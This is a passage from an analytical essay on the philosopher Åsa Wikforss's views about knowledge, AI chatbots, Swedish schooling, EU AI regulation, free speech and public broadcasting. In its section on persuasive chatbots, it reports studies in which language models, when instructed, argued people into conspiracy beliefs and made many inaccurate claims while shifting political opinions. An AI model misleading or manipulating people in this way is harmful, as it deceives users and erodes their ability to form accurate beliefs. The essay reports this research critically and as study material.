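This reply describes how chatbots work now, but does not show that they can never deserve trust. Companies can improve the chatbots' sourcing. Outside testers can publish error rates, as the broadcasters did, and a layperson can use those rates much as she uses a doctor's licence. She will still need some knowledge to choose a question, notice when an answer matters enough to check, and understand the source. That is a reason for a broad general education, but she does not need to know each subject well enough to spot the chatbot's errors.

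Deference also works better for facts than for decisions. Katarina Grafman told the Roschier panel that she worried most about people outsourcing their judgment by asking AI about decisions they once discussed with friends or colleagues. Wikforss's distinction between facts and values helps explain why deference suits decisions less well, since an expert can tell a voter what a law would do but not how much she should value the result.

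### Chatbots that persuade

Klingberg and Wikforss's fourth argument is that propagandists can easily manipulate people who know little about society and politics. They argue that chatbots increase this risk because others can use them to influence how people feel and think, and that resisting this requires knowledge. Knowing a chatbot's average error rate does not help here, because whoever runs the chatbot may have instructed it to mislead.

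The largest test of chatbots' political influence supports the first half of this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27 per cent. Adapting the message to the individual added little, as in the experiment with GPT-4 that Simon and Altay describe. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked better. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, the model moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and nearly 30 per cent of its checkable claims were inaccurate.

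A person who knows little about a subject is at a disadvantage in such a conversation, because she hears twenty claims in a few minutes and cannot tell which six are false. But the researchers recruited people to talk politics with a chatbot, and few voters may choose to do that for long outside an experiment.

It is less clear that knowledge would protect her. Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that the Americans with the most scientific literacy and numeracy were the most divided along cultural lines over the risks of climate change. That study measured general scientific literacy, not knowledge of the climate, so it does not refute Klingberg and Wikforss. But they need evidence that people who know more about an issue are harder to mislead about it, and the article offers none.

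Chatbots can also weaken people's false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

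This counts against Wikforss in two ways. First, the participants did not need expertise to benefit from the chatbot. Second, she has said that supplying the missing information does not cure knowledge resistance, but here information helped a good deal once it addressed each person's own reasons. Levy would have expected that, since he thinks people with bad beliefs respond sensibly to the evidence they have. Most participants still believed to some extent, so resistance may also play a part.

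A later experiment by some of the same researchers is much less reassuring. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for or against it. The chatbot was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and participants rated it more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories.

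So a chatbot can inform or mislead the same person, depending on who instructed it and how. This fits Wikforss's general view that people's beliefs depend on their environment, and it makes the rules for chatbots at least as important as what their users know. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) likewise treats people's control over their own beliefs as a political matter, one of several areas where language models put democracy at risk.

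### Learning with AI

Trials of AI tutors give conflicting answers on whether AI stops people from learning. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

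The trials differ in too many ways to show why they had opposite results. One possible reason is that teachers in Sierra Leone directed how pupils used the tutor, while university students with access to one could use it to avoid the work. The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained most, as Klingberg and Wikforss would expect if prior knowledge makes learning easier. A good tutor can therefore widen the gap between those who know a lot and those who don't, which is a problem for a democracy that needs shared knowledge, even when everyone learns something.

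Surveys are harder to interpret than trials. In the blog post *Då lär man sig ju inte nåt?*, the Swedish local politician Enfeldt (2026) reports that Andreas Schleicher, who runs the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, sees reason for concern in what pupils said about their use of AI. But Schleicher also found no clear trend, and other changes in school and society could explain the results. Although the question isn't settled, Angner (2026) suggests in *Ingen anställer den som slutat tänka* that students consider doing without AI tools during their education, even if it then takes longer.

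None of this directly tests the fear described at the start of the 2024 article. Even if AI tutors teach a subject very well, a student can lose interest in it because AI will do the job she was training for.

### The dispute over Swedish schools

If people need knowledge to use AI well, schools have to provide it. Long before ChatGPT, Wikforss was arguing that Swedish schools failed to do so. In *Ny kunskapssyn avgörande för Sveriges framtid* (Svenska Dagbladet, 2018), she and five co-signatories blame a "postmodern" view in the 1994 curriculum, which they describe as the view that knowledge is subjective and that each pupil must construct it. The 2011 curriculum kept this view. In social studies, for example, it required pupils to express and evaluate opinions but never specified which facts they should start from. Wikforss applied the same claim about domain-specific critical thinking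 to AI six years later.

The signatories also draw on psychology to argue that pupils who must direct their own learning too early may overload their working memory. They note that teachers lead more of the lessons in countries with good PISA results, but this is weaker evidence because those countries differ from Sweden in many other ways.

Klas Roth, a professor of education at Stockholm University, criticises the corresponding chapter of *Alternativa fakta*. Wikforss describes a school system in crisis there and cites falling results in international tests, but Roth objects that she does not discuss the rise in Sweden's PISA results. He also says she offers only "vague hints and unfounded claims" instead of showing how misreadings of postmodern philosophers reached the classroom and did harm. Roth has himself criticised constructivism, the idea that learners build their own knowledge.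 In early 2020, soon after more than 100,000 upper-secondary pupils had received the book as a gift, an article in Svenska Dagbladet accused it of statistical errors about Swedish schools.

The 2018 article partly answers Roth's objection about PISA, because the signatories concede that results had stopped falling but point out that Swedish pupils still only reached the OECD average. One signatory, Magnus Henrekson, later argued with Wennström in *Därför kan vi inte längre lita på Pisa* (2019) that Sweden had improved its latest results artificially, because a quarter of the pupils were not allowed to take the test or did not turn up. That argument does not answer Roth, because it concerns the round published in December 2019. He had finished his review before then and must have meant an earlier rise.

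In *Frida Beckmans Postmodernismen*, Magnússon (2023) counts Wikforss among debaters who blame postmodernism for the decline of Swedish schools, an account he says several historians of education have rejected. He thinks the shortage of teachers is more likely explained by working conditions, years of lagging pay and the hiring of unqualified staff, and he criticises the group for ignoring reforms that turned schooling into a market. He addresses the group's general account and does not examine Wikforss's own arguments individually.

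Part of the disagreement comes from confusing different ideas. IFN's *Konstruktivismen är utbredd i skolan* (2018), an article on Wikforss's side of the debate, distinguishes the belief that all facts are constructions from the teaching method in which teachers let pupils work on their own. A teacher can use this method and still believe firmly in facts, so evidence that it works badly does not show that postmodern philosophy caused the trouble.

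Wikforss could be wrong about why Swedish schools declined and still be right that people need knowledge to judge a chatbot's answers. The dispute matters more for deciding how to improve the schools. If the curriculum's view of knowledge caused the problem, a new curriculum could fix much of it, but if Magnússon is right, pupils will not learn much more until schools can recruit and keep qualified teachers.

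## Regulation, platforms, journalism and free speech

Better schools would take years to change what voters know. Wikforss also supports rules for technology companies, some limits on speech, and strong public service media. She has said less about how these measures would work than about why people should learn. She told Universitetsläraren that researchers now understand the problem much better, but have made less progress on solutions than they had hoped.

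### Who decides how chatbots behave?

Wikforss told the Roschier panel, "You cannot leave these decisions entirely to technology companies." The panel agreed that regulation and design choices are essential. The panel report adds, without attributing the point to anyone, that simulated empathy and humanlike interfaces are ethical choices, not neutral ones, and affect how emotionally entangled people become with machines. Wikforss may well agree, but the point is closest to what Pii Telakivi, who works on AI in mental health care, told the panel. She said that people insist a chatbot has no mind and still treat it like a social being, because its replies feel emotionally appropriate.

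The point does fit Wikforss's account of testimony, on which people should trust a source because it is reliable. A company can make a chatbot sound warmer without making it more accurate, and users may then trust it more for no good reason. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Narayanan Venkit, Gautam and Ghosh, 2026) argues that even the choice of a chatbot interface is not neutral. If this is right, companies face an ethical question about whether to use a chatbot at all before they decide how friendly it should sound.

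A strict rule could also prevent useful conversations, such as those that weakened conspiracy beliefs in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues. But a chatbot can discuss evidence without pretending to have feelings, so a regulator could restrict the pretence without restricting such conversations. Wikforss has not said exactly what she would restrict.

The platforms' record supports her view that companies should not decide alone. Universitetsläraren reports that X relaxed its rules against false and misleading information after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Meta did the same shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, and ended a collaboration with outside fact-checkers that had begun in 2016. Both companies also made it harder for researchers to get data. Because these policies were voluntary, the companies could drop them when the owner or the political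 climate changed.

Wikforss backs regulation only in general terms. She does not appear to have taken a public position on the EU's AI Act or Digital Services Act, on labels for AI-made content, or on whether platforms should be liable for what their users post. The EU's rules are therefore useful here only for comparison.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires companies that provide image, sound, video or text generators to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give companies until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of generators that were on the market before August.

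Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also clearly tell the audience that it was made with AI, no later than when they first see or hear it. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Artists and satirists may disclose a deepfake more discreetly, so that the notice does not spoil the work.

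The Digital Services Act adds duties for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and civic discourse. Article 35 lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. The platforms must also consider how people might manipulate their services with fake or automated accounts, which covers troll factories whether or not they use AI.

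These rules address convincing fake images and videos better than they address Wikforss's other worries. American Republicans labelled a deepfake of James Talarico in tiny letters in a corner, which would probably not meet the EU's requirement that labels be clear. But a hostile state can run a freely available model, remove the marks and ignore the duty to disclose. Article 50 also does not require private individuals to disclose deepfakes they make for purely personal purposes.

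The rules do less to address misplaced trust in chatbots. Telakivi argued that people already know a chatbot has no mind, so telling them again may change little. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover some political chatbots, but significant harm would be hard to prove when a chatbot has only shifted someone's opinion on taxes.

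A label identifying a text as AI-made also leaves out much of what a reader needs for source criticism, such as whether the text is true and who paid for it. An invented research institute could label its reports correctly and still mislead readers about its expertise.

Wikforss also worries that AI writing, even when it is accurate, takes away a reason for reading. "We read to know that we are not alone," she told the Roschier panel, whose report adds that this meaning is lost when there is no human author. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a publisher to tell readers that AI wrote a novel.

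### Do labels make people trust the wrong things?

Labels could affect how people judge unlabelled material. Suppose a voter sees 100 videos of politicians, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are deepfakes that she cannot recognise. Without labels, she should be 80 per cent confident in each video. If 15 of the deepfakes are labelled, 80 of the remaining 85 videos are genuine, so her confidence in an unlabelled video should rise to 94 per cent. The labels help her trust the genuine videos, but they also make the five unlabelled deepfakes more believable, and those probably come from the people most determined to deceive her.

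The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments published in 2020. When they put warnings on some false headlines, participants became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

Labels can also make people doubt genuine material. If seeing 15 labels makes the voter suspect that another 30 deepfakes have slipped through, her confidence in an unlabelled video falls to 65 per cent, lower than it would be without labels. Simon and Altay see the same danger in alarming news about AI.

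Evidence on other kinds of warning is more encouraging. At a Nobel Prize Summit in Washington in May 2023, Philip Howard of Oxford University presented a review suggesting that flagging and correcting misinformation improves people's learning, recall and trust in the system, according to the National Academies' *2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023). Unlike these warnings about false claims, however, an AI label may appear on content that is true.

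A speaker on another panel at the summit recommended digital signatures, which let people check where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A broadcaster could sign its genuine footage, so viewers would not have to assume that anything without an AI label is real. Signatures would be less useful for a secret recording from an anonymous source, who may have good reason not to sign it. Wikforss does not seem to have discussed labels or signatures.

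### Limits to free speech

Wikforss told Intellect Interviews that no country has unlimited free speech, not even the United States, and mentioned laws against defamation and hate speech. She is right about the general point, but American law protects hate speech unless it amounts to something like a threat or incitement to imminent violence. She said Germany goes further than other countries by banning Holocaust denial. She thinks some measures of this kind must be possible, because a democracy is allowed to protect itself against people who use its freedoms to destroy it.

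Wikforss says an open, knowledge-based debate must come before the decision, and everyone must be able to understand what the state is doing, why, what it wants to protect and what the risks are. She said it would be "totally paradoxical" to dismantle democratic rights in order to defend democracy.

Wikforss opposes blasphemy laws because people must be free to criticise religion. But when someone burned a Quran and threw bacon on it outside a mosque, she considered this incitement against a group because it targeted particular people. These examples give some idea of where she would limit speech, though she was discussing extremists, propaganda and religion, not AI. She did not propose a general ban on false statements.

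Critics fear any such rules will lead to official control of the truth. *The Misinformation Challenge* (2026), an article from the libertarian Mises Institute, warns against government bodies that can designate official versions of contested facts. Simon and Altay, who research news and misinformation, also worry that sweeping measures against AI-made misinformation could suppress legitimate dissent. They point out that governments make propaganda too, and that the US Department of Defense has explored creating fake online personas.

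The debate over the origin of COVID-19 shows how easily a moderation rule can remove a reasonable claim. When Intellect Interviews asked whether people had been too quick to dismiss the lab-leak theory, Wikforss distinguished the claim that a Chinese laboratory released the virus intentionally from the claim that it escaped by accident. She found it strange that people couldn't tell the two apart. Facebook removed posts saying that the virus was man-made until it reversed the policy in May 2021. But someone can believe that researchers altered a virus and then accidentally let it escape, so removing every claim that the virus was man-made also removes a version of the theory that Wikforss thinks deserves a hearing.

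Wikforss answers such critics by saying that open debate must come before any law. Debate is a good safeguard against a badly reasoned law, but it does little to stop a later government from misusing a sound one. Jesper Strömbäck told Universitetsläraren that the main threat to democracies today comes from leaders who win elections and then use democratic means to restrict democracy. Such leaders would find a law against disinformation useful, so the law would also need narrow definitions and independent courts.

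She applies a demanding test to other restrictions on freedom. Discussing Swedish proposals for zones where police could search people without the usual suspicion, she said politicians must admit they are limiting freedom and show that the measure will work and justifies the loss of freedom. Few rules against false statements would pass this test today. Howard told the summit that a surprising number of the roughly 4,500 papers his review had processed proposed solutions without testing them.

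The EU mostly avoids banning falsehoods that are otherwise legal. Enarsson explains in *Countering ‘Lawful but Awful’ Disinformation Online* that the EU relies on platforms' risk assessments and on soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that are not binding in themselves. *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that the act can also protect users' freedom of expression when platforms remove content as disinformation. *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation* describes this combination of safeguards, risk rules and cooperation with companies as a globally unique model.

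This approach fits Wikforss's views better than having a ministry decide what is true. But Enarsson also finds that EU rules rarely define disinformation precisely, so users cannot easily know what a platform is supposed to reduce, whereas Wikforss wants restrictions to be clear to everyone. A cautious platform may remove or hide more than the EU has asked for.

### Asking citizens

Wikforss made her most detailed suggestion at the Nobel PrizeUmmit. According to the National Academies, she described citizens' assemblies on climate policy in Britain and France and on electoral reform in British Columbia, and said the method might also work for misinformation and disinformation. Organisers choose the participants at random, experts inform them, and trained moderators keep the discussion from turning into insults. The participants' conclusions can then guide policy.

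An assembly like this could provide the open debate she wants before any limit on speech. The summit tried an online version in which participants discussed topics including whether to regulate algorithms and whether platforms should give researchers access. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed a related method called deliberative polling, said that organisers had used it in 120 projects in 50 countries and that it reduces extreme polarisation. Participants give their final views in confidential questionnaires, which protects them from group pressure.

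Distrust remains a problem because somebody has to choose the experts. An assembly may convince its few hundred participants without convincing the millions who only hear its conclusions on the news. Random selection does give those millions one reason to listen, because the participants are people like them rather than politicians.

### Public service media

According to Wikforss, public service media must both report objectively and stand up for fundamental democratic values. Beckman (2024) defends a similar view in *Public services demokratiska uppdrag. Fri åsiktsbildning och offentligt förnuft*. He argues that public broadcasters should do more than help citizens form opinions freely, because they are part of democracy's self-defence. He derives the values they should defend from the Swedish constitution.

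Objectivity does not require the false balance that Wikforss criticises. Strömbäck told Universitetsläraren that letting both sides speak makes sense for opinions but not for descriptions of reality. A broadcaster can therefore give opponents of a carbon tax a fair hearing without inviting someone to deny that the climate is warming.

Commercial news media cannot easily do the job alone. Lundqvist (2024), a professor of European law, writes that platforms use content from their users, including fake news, to attract advertising more effectively than national news organisations can. This weakens the link between journalism and advertising income. Public funding protects a broadcaster from this problem but makes it depend on politicians, who may want to punish it for unwelcome reporting.

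Trusted media cannot do much for people who distrust them. Most Sweden Democrat sympathisers do not trust Swedish Radio, so they may dismiss its fact-checks along with the rest of its news. Wikforss blames much of this distrust on propaganda, and mentions that the party's leader called public service broadcasting "left-liberal trash". She told Intellect Interviews that the conflict is "an insoluble problem", because these listeners see accurate reporting on climate change as biased. She said broadcasters cannot accommodate them by being less objective, reporting fewer facts about the climate or giving up democratic values.

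She is right about the facts, because a broadcaster that left out climate research to win back sceptics would mislead them and everyone else. The duty to defend democratic values is harder, because a listener can object to how a broadcaster interprets those values without resisting any knowledge. Beckman's appeal to the constitution helps by limiting which values the broadcaster may promote, but journalists still have to decide what equality or free speech means in a particular dispute.

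Broadcasters can also explain how they select stories, correct their own mistakes quickly, and cover subjects that distrustful listeners care about, none of which requires reporting fewer facts. When Intellect Interviews asked about Ground News, a service that shows whether mainly left-wing or right-wing media have covered a story, Wikforss called the idea "really interesting". She added that journalists must not select news in a way that clearly serves an agenda.

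Ola Svenonius's review of research on corrections, described in Universitetsläraren, found inconsistent results overall. Corrections worked best when they came immediately and from the original source of the false information or, failing that, from an expert. A politician who withdraws a false claim about an election may therefore persuade supporters whom Swedish Radio cannot reach.

Broadcasting can change beliefs when people listen. Rachel Glennerster of the University of Chicago told the summit about a randomised trial of a science-based radio campaign on family planning. The researchers varied which stations ran the programmes and which women received a radio, and found large changes in beliefs and practices. But giving someone a radio does not make her trust the station, and the trial did not study listeners whose politicians had spent years telling them not to trust it.
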